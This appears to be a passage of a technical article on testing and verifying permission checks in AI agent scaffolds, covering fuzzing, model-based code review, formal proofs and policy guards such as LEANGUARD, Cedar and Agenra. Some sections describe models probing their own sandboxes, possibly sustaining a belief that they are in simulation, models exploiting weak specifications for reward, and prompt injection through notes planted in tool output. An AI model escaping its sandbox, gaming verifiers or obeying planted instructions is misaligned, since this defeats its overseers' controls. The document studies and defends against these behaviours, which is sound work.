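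A test suite can also reach full coverage and still miss the fault in the running example. One test calls `check` with a list of 101 harmless paths and asserts that it returns "ask". Another replaces `check` with a stand-in that always returns "ask", turns on `unattended` and asserts that `decide` returns "allow". Both pass, and together with a few routine tests they satisfy MC/DC for both functions. Yet no test runs the two functions together on a long list that contains a forbidden path.

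### Forcing errors to happen

Many dangerous branches run only when something in the environment fails, such as a full disk or a missing program. Changing the input rarely causes such failures. Fault injection causes them deliberately, usually by replacing an operation with a version that reports an error on command.

A systematic version goes through the program's possible failures one by one:

1. Run a test normally and number each operation that could fail.
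2. Run it again and make operation 1 fail, then again with operation 2, and so on.
3. After each run, check that the protection held. For a scaffold, this could mean that no tool call ran without a completed check.

A test with 200 operations that can fail needs 200 extra runs to make each one fail in turn. Covering every pair of failures takes another 19,900 runs, so most teams test only single faults or pick pairs by hand.

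Fault injection lets engineers test an error branch without having to imagine how the error could occur. At Cloudflare in November 2025, the loading step correctly returned an error when a file listed too many features, and the calling code then crashed. To find this with an ordinary test, an engineer would have had to think of trying a file with more than 200 features, when the usual number was about 60. With fault injection, the engineer would only have had to make the loading step return an error. The same approach would show what happens in the HBase branch commented "Will never happen", or whether a coding agent continues without its sandbox when bubblewrap is missing.

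It would not have found the fault in `check`, where no operation fails. The function sees a long list and returns an ordinary answer.

### Fuzzing agent frameworks and tool servers

A fuzzer for C programs can rely on crashes to reveal mistakes. An unchecked "allow" doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer could enter the 100-path branch thousands of times without reporting it. Somebody has to supply an oracle, a rule for recognizing a wrong result. For permission checks there is a simple one:

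> `decide` returns "allow" ⟹ no path in the call matches the deny list

The tester can implement the right-hand side as a slow loop with no length limit, since speed hardly matters in a test, and compare the two sides after every run.

Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LogicHunter*, encountered the same problem in frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI. Defects appear as ordinary error messages or silently wrong results, and it is often unclear whether an error is a bug or a proper refusal of bad input. The frameworks also check the structure of their inputs strictly, so conventional fuzzers spend most of their effort on inputs that fail these checks. LogicHunter uses the frameworks' specifications to generate inputs and an AI agent to help judge the results. It found 40 previously unknown bugs in three widely used frameworks, of which developers had confirmed 30 and fixed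 26 by publication. The existing tools used for comparison reported none. The total doesn't show how many of the bugs weakened a protection, but it suggests that a clean report from an ordinary fuzzer is weak evidence that this kind of software is free of bugs.

Fuzzers can also target tool servers, which offer tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, and the server carries out the request. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) points out that many servers have direct access to files, processes and the network, but rely on the agent to make sure the arguments are safe. The author of such a server has included "the agent sends only harmless arguments" in E. A fuzzer that sends arguments straight to the server drops this assumption.

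The largest recent figures come from an audit of live servers rather than from fuzzing. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the live servers it tested had no login layer based on OAuth, a common standard, though some may have had other protection. It also counted 687 tools that let a caller run shell commands without any access control, so these tools had no guard condition for a developer to misjudge. Of the servers it had confirmed, 41.6% disappeared between two rounds of measurements about three days apart, so a test result may describe a server that no longer exists.

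### States that only a test can produce

Testing can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a branch is reported as reachable but the real program can never enter it. A fuzzer usually tests code through a small driver program, called a fuzz harness (unrelated to the "harness" around an agent). The driver calls one function directly, skipping everything that normally happens before that call.

In the version of the running example where `handle` rejects lists of more than 100 paths, a driver that calls `check` directly with 101 paths will enter the dangerous branch within seconds. But if every route to `check` goes through `handle`, the program can't reach that branch. Fault injection has a similar problem when it forces an error that the operation can't produce. Developers who receive several such false reports may start to ignore all reports, including those about branches the program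 can reach.

Language models now write many of these drivers, and the choice of function affects how much we can trust a report. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) studied three systems using 85 functions from open-source C projects. Two write a driver for any function the user names. The third, Sherpa, looks for entry points whose input an attacker controls, which should avoid many states that the full program can't produce.

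Testers usually address this by replaying each finding from outside. For the 100-path branch, the tester sends the same list to the running scaffold as an ordinary tool call. If the scaffold allows the call, the list is a genuine witness that the branch can be reached. If `handle` refuses it, only this cap stops the list from reaching the dangerous branch, and the tester should record that next to the cap before somebody raises it.

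## AI models as reviewers of reachability

A language model can assess from a scaffold's code whether a branch can run, without anyone first writing a test generator or a formal specification. It can do this in any common programming language and explain its answer in plain English. How much an engineer should trust the answer depends mostly on whether it is "reachable" or "unreachable".

If the model answers that the 100-path function can return an unchecked "allow", it can supply a witness, such as a call with 101 paths in an unattended run, and an engineer can run the scaffold on that call. If the witness works, the answer is correct even if the model guessed. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, equipped with tools for tracing data through a program, found a previously unreported memory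 error in an image library and produced an input that triggered it. A separate memory-error detector confirmed the result.

If the model's answer is that the branch is unreachable, there is no input to run that would confirm it. The explanation may be convincing but omit a caller or a setting that makes the branch reachable. An engineer can rely on the answer only if it comes with a proof that a separate program checks, such as an invariant that a solver confirms.

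| Model's answer | How to check it | Cost if it is wrong and nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Reachable" | Run the witness | Somebody spends time on a harmless branch |
| "Unreachable" | Have a separate program check a proof | The dangerous branch stays in the product |

A failed witness doesn't settle the matter, since a different input might still reach the branch.

### Splitting a path into small questions

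Most measurements of how well models judge reachability come from bug finding. A static analyzer, which examines code without running it, might warn that a null pointer created in one function could reach another function that uses it. Analyzers often over-approximate the paths a program can take, so many of these warnings describe paths that can't occur. A model that dismisses a warning for that reason classifies the path as unreachable, and researchers can count how often that classification is wrong.

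*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, a system that checks whether the code path behind a bug warning can execute. It takes the warning and the chain of function calls that leads to it, and analyzes the functions one at a time.

1. It picks out the conditions that decide whether execution gets through the function. Conditions that enclose the way out must be true, and conditions that would make the function leave early must be false.
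2. The model works out which values each variable in those conditions can have, given the starting assumption (for example, that a certain pointer is null). If a condition calls another function, the model can fetch that function's code, and then the code of functions further down, for up to five rounds.
3. The model translates the conditions and values into a script for a constraint solver. If the script contains an error, the model gets up to three attempts to fix it.
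4. If the solver finds a contradiction, the system dismisses the warning. Otherwise it carries the constraints into the next function.

Write c₁ to cₖ for the conditions that must be true and d₁ to dₘ for the early exits. The solver then looks for values that satisfy:

> c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ ∧ ¬d₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬dₘ ∧ (the value ranges that the model worked out)

In the version of the running example with a cap in `handle`, the solver would find a contradiction between the cap and the guard in `check`. But the constraints depend on the model's judgment that both functions use the same list. If that judgment is wrong, the contradiction doesn't show that the guard is unreachable. A contradiction found this way is therefore weaker evidence than a proof from a verifier that derives the constraints from the code itself.

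The advantage is that the model only answers small questions. In one false alarm from the Linux kernel, two flags became true only if a pointer was not null, and the code used the pointer only if both flags were true. Each condition was easy to understand, but many irrelevant ones surrounded them.

### How often models dismissed real bugs

Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA, using GPT-4o-mini as the model, on 364 warnings that three analyzers had raised about the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the media library Libav. People had labeled each warning and judged 45 to be real bugs.

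| Type of warning | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 72% | 3 of 45 |
| Buffer overflow | 86% | No real bugs in the data |
| Use of memory after its release | 96% | No real bugs in the data |

Only the first row measures both kinds of mistake. The system wrongly treated 28% of the impossible null-pointer paths as reachable and 7% of the real bugs as unreachable. In the other two rows, a program that dismissed every warning would have scored 100%.

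On one analyzer's null-pointer warnings, LLM4PFA removed 71% of the false alarms. This fell to 26% when the model could not fetch other functions' code, and to 30% when it had to translate all the constraints at once. The all-at-once version kept a warning about one real kernel bug that the full system dismissed, but only because its script failed and LLM4PFA keeps a warning when the solver gives no answer. Failing closed in this way is the right choice for anyone reviewing a permission check.

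The industrial study *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (January 2026) is less encouraging about false "unreachable" answers. Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent, 105 of them real bugs. They ran LLM4PFA with four larger models, all since superseded, and took a majority vote over three runs.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed | Share of dismissals that were correct |
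|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% | 96% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% | 95% |

Du and colleagues describe this as removing nearly all false alarms "while maintaining high recall" (the share of real bugs kept). They also acknowledge that companies expect recall of at least 90%, which LLM4PFA did not reach with any of the models. Simply asking Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step did reach it, but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. They suggest letting the system replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review, each of which takes about ten minutes per alarm. That seems reasonable for ordinary bugs, but the system dismisses one real problem in eight, which is hard to accept in the final check on a branch that skips a deny list.

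In SV-COMP, the verification contest described earlier, answering "unreachable" gains points on average only if the tool is right more than 94% of the time. Under that scoring, the dismissals in the last column would average roughly zero points. This result depends on the mix of alarms, since dismissals are right more often when fewer of the alarms are real.

For the same reason, overall accuracy can be misleading. LineVul, an older system in the Tencent study, was 76% accurate because it dismissed every alarm and 76% of the alarms were false.

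The alarms that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. Permission code that handles many special cases can easily be this long and have this many conditionals.

### False alarms across whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026, since revised with newer models) tested tools on searching entire projects instead of judging one warning at a time. It compared five specialized tools built on language models, four conventional analyzers and two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured misses on 265 known vulnerabilities and false alarms on 24 current open-source projects or modules.

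| Tools | Share of sampled warnings that were false (C/C++) | Share that were false (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9% (2 of 22) | 32% (7 of 22) |
| Claude Code | 74% (40 of 54) | 82% (63 of 77) |
| Specialized AI tools | 81–96% | 79–100% |
| Conventional analyzers | 86–100% | 77–93% |

Codex made about 32 tool calls for each warning it reported, and Claude Code about 21. Li and colleagues think the extra checking helps explain the gap. However, they used Codex to judge which of the 6,442 sampled warnings, including its own, were false. People checked 621 of these judgments and agreed with 94% of them, so the overall results are probably sound, but Codex's own figures may make it look somewhat better than it is.

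Of the 5,896 false alarms, 63% came from treating a harmless piece of code as relevant to a vulnerability. The second most common cause, at 15%, was truncated context, where a tool judged a function without following the data into other functions or files. For example, Claude Code warned that a Linux function could return without releasing memory, but the function that called it cleaned up the memory after any such failure. A reviewer who reads `check` but not `handle` would make the same mistake. The 15% may understate how often truncated context contributed, because a false alarm with both causes was counted only under the first.

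False "reachable" claims in the strict sense were less common. About 7% of the false alarms relied on a path that the program's structure ruled out, and another 4% relied on a path that its conditions or values ruled out. In the text editor Vim, for instance, a model proposed a path through both the Windows version of a function and the version for another operating system, which never appear in the same build.

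The agents also missed many known vulnerabilities. Codex and Claude Code each found about 60% of those in C and C++. In Java, Codex found 64% and Claude Code 82%. A miss doesn't always mean that an agent wrongly judged code unreachable, since it may never have examined that code. But one of Claude Code's misses did involve a mistake about reachability. It treated a block of memory as released because the release appeared further down in the function. The function could return before reaching that line, so the release could be skipped, as a security check was in Apple's "goto fail" bug.

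The agents did better when the researchers gave them a list of the project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory. Codex went from finding 68% of the memory leaks to 90%, and Claude Code from 80% to 96%. Someone asking a model to review the 100-path function could similarly give it a list of everything that calls `check`, which a conventional tool can produce.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments, but its reviewers sometimes took the warnings for false alarms. As a result, some of the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

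### Five permission modules from open-source agents

Few studies look at scaffold code itself. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) reviews five permission and governance files from four open-source agent projects (OpenCode, Hermes, Goose and OpenHuman). Four files are code, and the fifth is an instruction document for an agent.

Kwon sorts the defects into four classes. One of them, "dead correctness code", covers guards that are "mathematically unreachable given input constraints". The main example comes from a file that scores how fresh an agent's memories are:

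> recall = 2^(−age / half-life), with age ≥ 0 and half-life > 0

2 raised to any real power is positive, so a guard for values below zero never triggers. The constraints matter only for the result's upper limit of 1. The guard is harmless, but it suggests that its author was unsure what the formula could produce. The pattern-matching tool Semgrep reported nothing in any of the four code files because none of its rules works out the range of a formula. An abstract interpreter that tracks intervals could probably detect the dead guard.

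Kwon then tested whether a detailed review protocol helps a model find such defects. A quality engineer had read the files and listed eight problems, including the dead guards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each file twice, once with the protocol and once with a simple request to find all defects.

| Test | Problems fully identified with the protocol | With the simple request |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
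| Re-test, three passes | 6 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The protocol appeared to clearly outperform the simple request in the first test, but Kwon withdrew that conclusion after a re-test. One of the protocol's two hits in the first test was the dead-guard problem. However, both reviews had taken place in the same session, and the grader knew which prompt had produced each. For the re-test, Kwon ran every review in a separate session and used a grader that did not know which prompt had produced it. The protocol's advantage shrank to a single hit, and the model found the dead guards every time it was given the simple request.

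Neither test can establish much, given that they rest on eight problems, one person's list and a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Kwon later ran a larger test with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, fixing the analysis in advance. It covered 184 reviews and 16 known problems, half of them taken from files with publicly disclosed security flaws. Opus's rate of full identifications was 17 percentage points higher than Haiku's, with a 95% interval of 7 to 26. The protocol again gave no benefit, and it did slightly worse than a one-sentence prompt when partial hits were also counted. The protocol is much longer, which may have been the problem. For a team choosing a reviewer, the results favor paying for a stronger model over writing an elaborate prompt.

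Models from three different families graded the reviewers' original findings without knowing their source, and judged roughly a tenth to a fifth of them factually wrong about the code. In one finding, originally graded as most severe, the reviewer considered an error in Goose dangerous because it leaves a list of read-only tools empty. But Goose automatically approves only tools on that list, so when the list is empty it approves none and the code fails closed.

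### Whether a reassuring note sways the reviewer

Dangerous branches often have comments explaining why they are supposedly safe. The 50-part limit in Claude Code had the comment "Fifty is generous", and an empty error handler in HBase had the comment "Will never happen". A model reviewing the code also reads these comments.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how false notes affect a model's verdict. They took C and C++ functions in two versions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and asked models to classify each as safe or vulnerable. Each function came with notes that appeared to be from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others falsely described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing. The study covered 16,572 reviews by 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies.

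False assurances reduced the share of vulnerable functions that models found. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The share fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False warnings never significantly lowered a model's accuracy on repaired functions, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

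Accuracy hides part of the effect, since a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will look immune to reassurance. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

> shift from assurances = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true note)
>
> shift from warnings = P("vulnerable" | false warning) − P("vulnerable" | true note)

For seven models they tested after fixing this measure, the first shift averaged +0.11 and the second −0.06. A negative value means the warnings backfired.

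The models could spot most of the false assurances but usually didn't dispute them during reviews. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. They suggest that models look for something when told it is missing but stop looking when told it is present.

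Evidence about comments is mixed. Liu and Gao cite one study in which comments with invented safety claims helped vulnerable code get past AI detectors, and another, with 100 samples, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Other context can matter too. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the model missed a flaw when the code was attributed to a "principal security engineer" but found it when the same code was attributed to a "junior developer".

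Liu and Gao list "a path is infeasible" among the guarantees that a reviewing model should not take on trust, although they tested claims that a check exists, not claims that a branch can't run. Telling the reviewer to be skeptical did not reliably help. The best such instruction raised detection under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 8 points on new functions, which could have been chance. Checking each claim in a separate call and showing the reviewer which claims the code contradicted worked better. On functions not used to develop the method, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could also have been chance.

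For a scaffold, this would mean taking the claim "nobody sends more than 100 paths" out of the comments and asking about it separately. The claim is about users, so it can't be confirmed from the code, and a careful checker should mark it as an unproved assumption about the environment.

### Proofs written by models

A model can also write a proof that another program checks, so that nobody has to trust the model's own judgment. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer states what a function's callers must guarantee and what the function guarantees in return. A verifier then accepts or rejects the code. The model can make any number of bad attempts, because only code that the verifier accepts is used.

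In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained open-source models using the verifier's verdict as a reward. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of this gain came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's error messages, the share of tasks solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

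It is easy to see how this could happen with the 100-path function. Each of the following specifications sounds relevant:

| Specification | True of the original code? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `check` never returns "allow" for more than 100 paths | Yes | `decide` can turn the "ask" into "allow" |
| For lists of up to 100 paths, `decide` allows a call only if no path matches the deny list | Yes | Longer lists |
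| For lists of any length, `decide` allows a call only if no path matches the deny list | No | A function that refuses everything would also satisfy it |

A model could prove either of the first two, and a separate program would confirm the proof, but the dangerous behavior would remain. If the task is to write a new `decide` that satisfies the third, the shortest solution is to always return "deny". To rule that out, the task must also require `decide` to allow some calls.

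Models are getting better at writing proofs quickly. In a small pilot, Tan raised the share of problems solved from 46% to 69% without retraining the model, by splitting each proof into smaller goals and feeding errors back. Early results on a benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library were weak. As proof writing gets easier, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, because no verifier can check whether it matches what people meant. Tan mentions a project in advanced mathematics where a team of experts needed a month just to state one key theorem in a form the computer could read. A permission rule is much simpler, but its author still has to decide, for example, whether a link to a forbidden file counts as that file. Claude Code's developers had to change their answer to that question.

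### A model that examines its own sandbox

Anthropic advises testers to have a model look for weaknesses in its sandbox before they run a hacking evaluation on it. The model first reviews the configuration without running anything, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the set-up has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends that testers check the sandbox at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

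The advice to test a sandbox with the same model that will later run in it addresses a weakness of fuzzing, which is that the test inputs may be very different from the agent's. The same model is likely to try similar things in testing and in use. If it escapes during testing, engineers also have a concrete example they can reproduce, and they can fix the flaw that allowed it. Anthropic has used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

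A report that the model found no way out is much weaker evidence. It depends on the model trying as hard under supervision as during a real task, and on it reporting honestly. Anthropic's preliminary investigation in August suggested that its models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. An evaluation can also give a model a stronger reason to leave, for example when its assigned target goes offline.

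### Shared blind spots

A model may be a poor reviewer of a scaffold it wrote. Kwon argues that the same training shapes how the model writes and reviews code, so a reasoning error that produced a defect is likely to make the model miss it during review. This is plausible, but Kwon's experiments don't test it, because they never compare a model's reviews of its own code with its reviews of other code.

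The size of the problem depends on how far the mistakes overlap. For a writer or first reviewer A and a second reviewer B:

> P(both miss a flaw) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it | A missed it)

In the study by Li and colleagues, Codex missed 36% of the known Java vulnerabilities and Claude Code missed 18%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 6.5% of the vulnerabilities would be missed by both. If Codex missed everything that Claude Code missed, that figure would be 18%. The two agents come from different companies, but both tended to miss vulnerabilities in larger files, so their mistakes are probably related to some extent. Using a model from another family helps with errors that come from one company's training, but helps less with difficulties that all current models share.

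Kwon's tests give slight evidence of such common difficulties. Three of the eight problems on the engineer's list concerned the instruction document, which among other things seemed to break off partway through a section. The model missed all three in every run, whichever prompt it was given. The engineer, who was not an expert programmer, noticed them.

A shared blind spot can't make a false witness work or get an invalid proof past a sound checker, but it can still affect which branches anyone examines and what the specification includes. If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding, and the checker will accept the result. A person can reduce this risk by writing down I and E, the permitted inputs and environment assumptions, before asking for a review. If the person asks only whether `check` is correct, a model from any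 company may make the same assumption as whoever wrote `check`, that somebody reads every "ask".

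## Designs that make the dangerous branch harmless or remove it

Proofs, tests and reviews all try to establish whether the dangerous branch can run. A team can often sidestep that question by changing what the branch does, which also leaves a smaller claim to check:

A branch is unreachable if no combination of permitted input and environment makes it run. It is harmless if running it never leads to an unchecked "allow".

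The first claim depends on users, configuration and every caller of `check`. An engineer can usually settle the second by reading the branch and the code that uses its result.

### Three ways to rewrite the 100-path function

The smallest change is to refuse long lists:

```
if length(paths) > 100:
    return "deny"
```

`decide` only changes an "ask", so it returns this refusal unchanged. The drawback is that large legitimate jobs have to be split. An agent that renames a function in 300 files has to make three calls, and if something stops the third, the function is renamed in only some of the files.

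Another option is to apply the deny rules before the limit:

```
for each path in paths:
    if path matches deny_list:
        return "deny"
if length(paths) > 100:
    return "ask"
return "allow"
```

Now "ask" means that the program has compared every path and found nothing forbidden, but the call is unusually large. `decide` can turn that into "allow" overnight without violating a deny rule. Claude Code's newer command parser uses the same order. This order takes more time, because the limit no longer prevents a slow comparison.

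The third option is to delete the limit, which leaves no threshold for anyone to misjudge. But this takes as long as the second version, and nobody gets a prompt about unusually large calls.

| Version | 101 harmless paths, unattended | 101 paths, one forbidden, unattended | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Allows | Allows | The deny list stops working |
| Refuse above the limit | Refuses | Refuses | Agents must split large jobs |
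| Deny rules first | Allows | Refuses | Long lists take longer to check |
| No limit | Allows | Refuses | The same, and no prompt for large calls |

How much the extra time matters depends on how the program compares paths with rules. With 100,000 paths and 1,000 deny rules, the simple loop makes 100 million comparisons, which take 100 seconds at a microsecond each. If the rules name whole folders, the program can store them in a lookup table and look up each folder that contains a given path. For paths ten folders deep, that takes a million lookups, or about a second. Rules with wildcards need a different method.

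Some designers limit how long rules take to evaluate by restricting what the rules can contain. Amazon did this in Cedar, an open-source language for writing permission policies. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that the language has no loops, so the time to evaluate a policy usually grows in proportion to the policy's size, and at worst with the square of its size.

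Even so, Cedar's documentation recommends that services accepting arbitrary inputs limit their size, because very large ones could exhaust the machine's memory. A scaffold whose code sets no limit is still limited by its hardware, and its developers probably haven't decided what should happen when it reaches that limit. It may therefore be most sensible for the 100-path function to apply the deny rules first and also refuse any list above some much higher limit.

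A team could instead change `decide` so that "ask" becomes "deny" in unattended runs. That would fix the problem but also refuse every borderline call in those runs. A narrower fix would have `check` return "ask" for borderline calls and "unchecked" for calls it has not examined, so `decide` can refuse only the unexamined calls.

### LEANGUARD's admission rule

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guard for agents that keeps these two results apart. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call. Before the tool runs, a piece of code called an adapter looks up the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order. The guard then applies three kinds of rule:

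- A permit marks a kind of action as allowed in principle. If no permit applies, the guard refuses.
- A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
- A forbid blocks an action even if a permit covers it.

Rules can refer to earlier events. One rule requires the agent to look up a flight before cancelling it, and another lets it modify an order only once. The guard records each permitted action before the tool runs, so an agent that gets an unclear result can't repeat a single-use action.

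For the rules that apply to a given call, the decision is:

> allow ⟺ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (every relevant rule evaluates without error)

The last condition handles missing facts. Suppose a shop forbids refunds on disputed orders, and one order is missing its "disputed" field. A program that treats a missing value as false will treat the order as undisputed, so the rule won't apply and the refund will go through. LEANGUARD treats the missing value as an error, and any error makes it refuse the call.

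| "Disputed" field | If missing counts as false | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| True | Refuses | Refuses |
| False | Allows | Allows |
| Missing | Allows | Refuses |

The agent can't supply the missing fact itself. In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, an attacker plants a note in a tool's output that says the customer has already approved an exchange. The note doesn't satisfy the guard because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence.

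The main theorem is that whenever LEANGUARD returns "allow", the call satisfies the formula. To give the theorem meaning, Sankar and colleagues defined what the rules mean separately from the program that evaluates them, then proved that the two agree for every possible history of events. A shortcut like the 100-path limit would make the proof fail, because long inputs for which the evaluator skipped some rules and returned "allow" would be counterexamples. The computer checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so they add no time to individual calls.

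### What LEANGUARD stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested the guard with five small Qwen models from Alibaba. One benchmark has 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Another, DTap, mixes harmless tasks with direct attacks, in which the attacker instructs the agent, and indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden in something the agent reads.

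| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD, with reasons for each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran, customer service | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer-service tasks solved | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded, DTap | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded, DTap | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks solved, DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because the guard runs only the calls its rules allow and the same rules define which calls are forbidden. The 33 forbidden calls in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs are more informative. That count is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterward whether a customer had consented. The guard had little effect on how many of these tasks were solved, and the 1.8-point drop could be chance.

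Most of the drop from 53.1% to 12.5% on DTap comes from the permissions the researchers chose rather than from failing closed. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything, so any harmless task that involved booking a trip or sending an e-mail was bound to fail. Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved without the guard but failed with it, and recorded the guard's first intervention in each.

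| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refused to register a medical patient, so later steps failed too | 992 |
| Refused another change that the agent had no permission to make | 810 |
| Could not determine what the call would do | 67 |
| Found a missing record or a similar error | 36 |
| None | 13 |

Only the 67 and the 36, about 5% of the total, began with a check that the guard could not complete. Failing closed may block more than this share suggests, since a refusal for lack of permission could hide an error that would have come later. For the phone company, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, agents solved 75.1% of those tasks without the guard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

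The same permissions also make the security results look too good, because an agent that can't change anything is hard to misuse. The attack figures are therefore weak evidence of how secure a guard would be if it also let agents do useful work. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, which a guard on tool calls can't prevent.

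LEANGUARD refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands. These refusals are consistent with its rule, but they are the more worrying result for coding agents, which are of little use without the shell. Their scaffolds have to let some commands run without fully determining their effects, which is why the sandbox matters so much for these agents.

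### Forbid rules that fail open in Cedar

Cedar, by contrast, ignores any policy that causes an error, for example by reading a field that doesn't exist. It has permit and forbid policies, and allows a request if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is.

Cedar can safely ignore a faulty permit policy because doing so can only remove access, but ignoring a faulty forbid policy can grant access. *One Cloud Please*, a website about cloud computing, gives an example in which one policy permits everything and another forbids everything unless the request came through an administrators' network. If the application leaves out the field that records the network, the forbid policy causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and the permit policy lets the request through.

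This is compatible with what Amazon has proved. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties, including "forbid trumps permit", which means that Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy is satisfied. A policy that ends in an error isn't satisfied, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Someone who knows only the property's name could easily expect a forbid policy that ends in an error to block the request too.

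Amazon's main remedy is a validator that checks policies against a schema, which describes the data the application will supply. The validator rejects a policy that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy that passes validation won't cause a type error, provided the request and data match the schema and the things the policy names exist. Validation is optional, though. The validator also catches misspelled names, which would otherwise cause no error. In an example in the Cedar documentation, a policy contains `Uzer` instead of `User`. No such type exists, so the policy never matches anything. The same mistake in a forbid policy would mean that a protective check never runs, as in Apple's "goto fail" bug.

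An application can also make Cedar fail closed from outside. According to Cutler and colleagues, Cedar returns a list of the policies that caused errors along with its decision. A few lines in the application are enough:

```
if decision is "allow" and errors is not empty:
    send_alert(errors)
    return "deny"
```

This adds something close to LEANGUARD's error condition. But Amazon's default has the advantage that one badly written policy can't block every request Cedar checks against it.

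### Permissions that run out in Agenra

Amazon has also proved that Cedar's decisions don't depend on the order of the policies. Order matters more when permissions can run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a guard, also partly written in Lean, for permissions such as "send one e-mail to this address".

Agenra checks each call in a fixed order. In outline, it first refuses calls that are malformed, exceed a limit or match an explicit deny rule. Then it returns "pause" if the call is still waiting for something, such as a review. After that, it applies the rules about where the data came from and what the agent did earlier. A call that matches a deny rule therefore never reaches the "pause" stage, and a paused call doesn't run. In the 100-path function, by contrast, "ask" came before the deny list.

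The order of the permissions themselves can have odd effects. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the guard uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover both files:

| Permissions, each usable once | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B; 2. A | Allows | Refuses |
| 1. A or B; 2. A | Refuses | Allows |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves nothing for B. The looser rule has broken a legitimate job and allowed a forbidden one. Agenra includes a checker that compares the old and new permissions and tries to prove that every job the old ones allowed will still work. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every job working and none of the other 30. An approved change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit from one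 e-mail to two keeps every old job working but also allows a second e-mail.

### What the proofs leave to trust

All three systems rely on code and facts outside their proofs.

| System | What its makers proved | If a rule can't be evaluated | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | The running decision procedure matches the meaning of the rules | Refuses the call | The adapter, the rules themselves, and the records of customers' consent |
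| Agenra | Properties of functions in the running Lean core | Refuses calls with missing or malformed data | The Python code around the core, and the descriptions of tools and data sources |
| Cedar | Properties of a model of the engine | Ignores the policy | The match between the model and the engine, and the data the application supplies |

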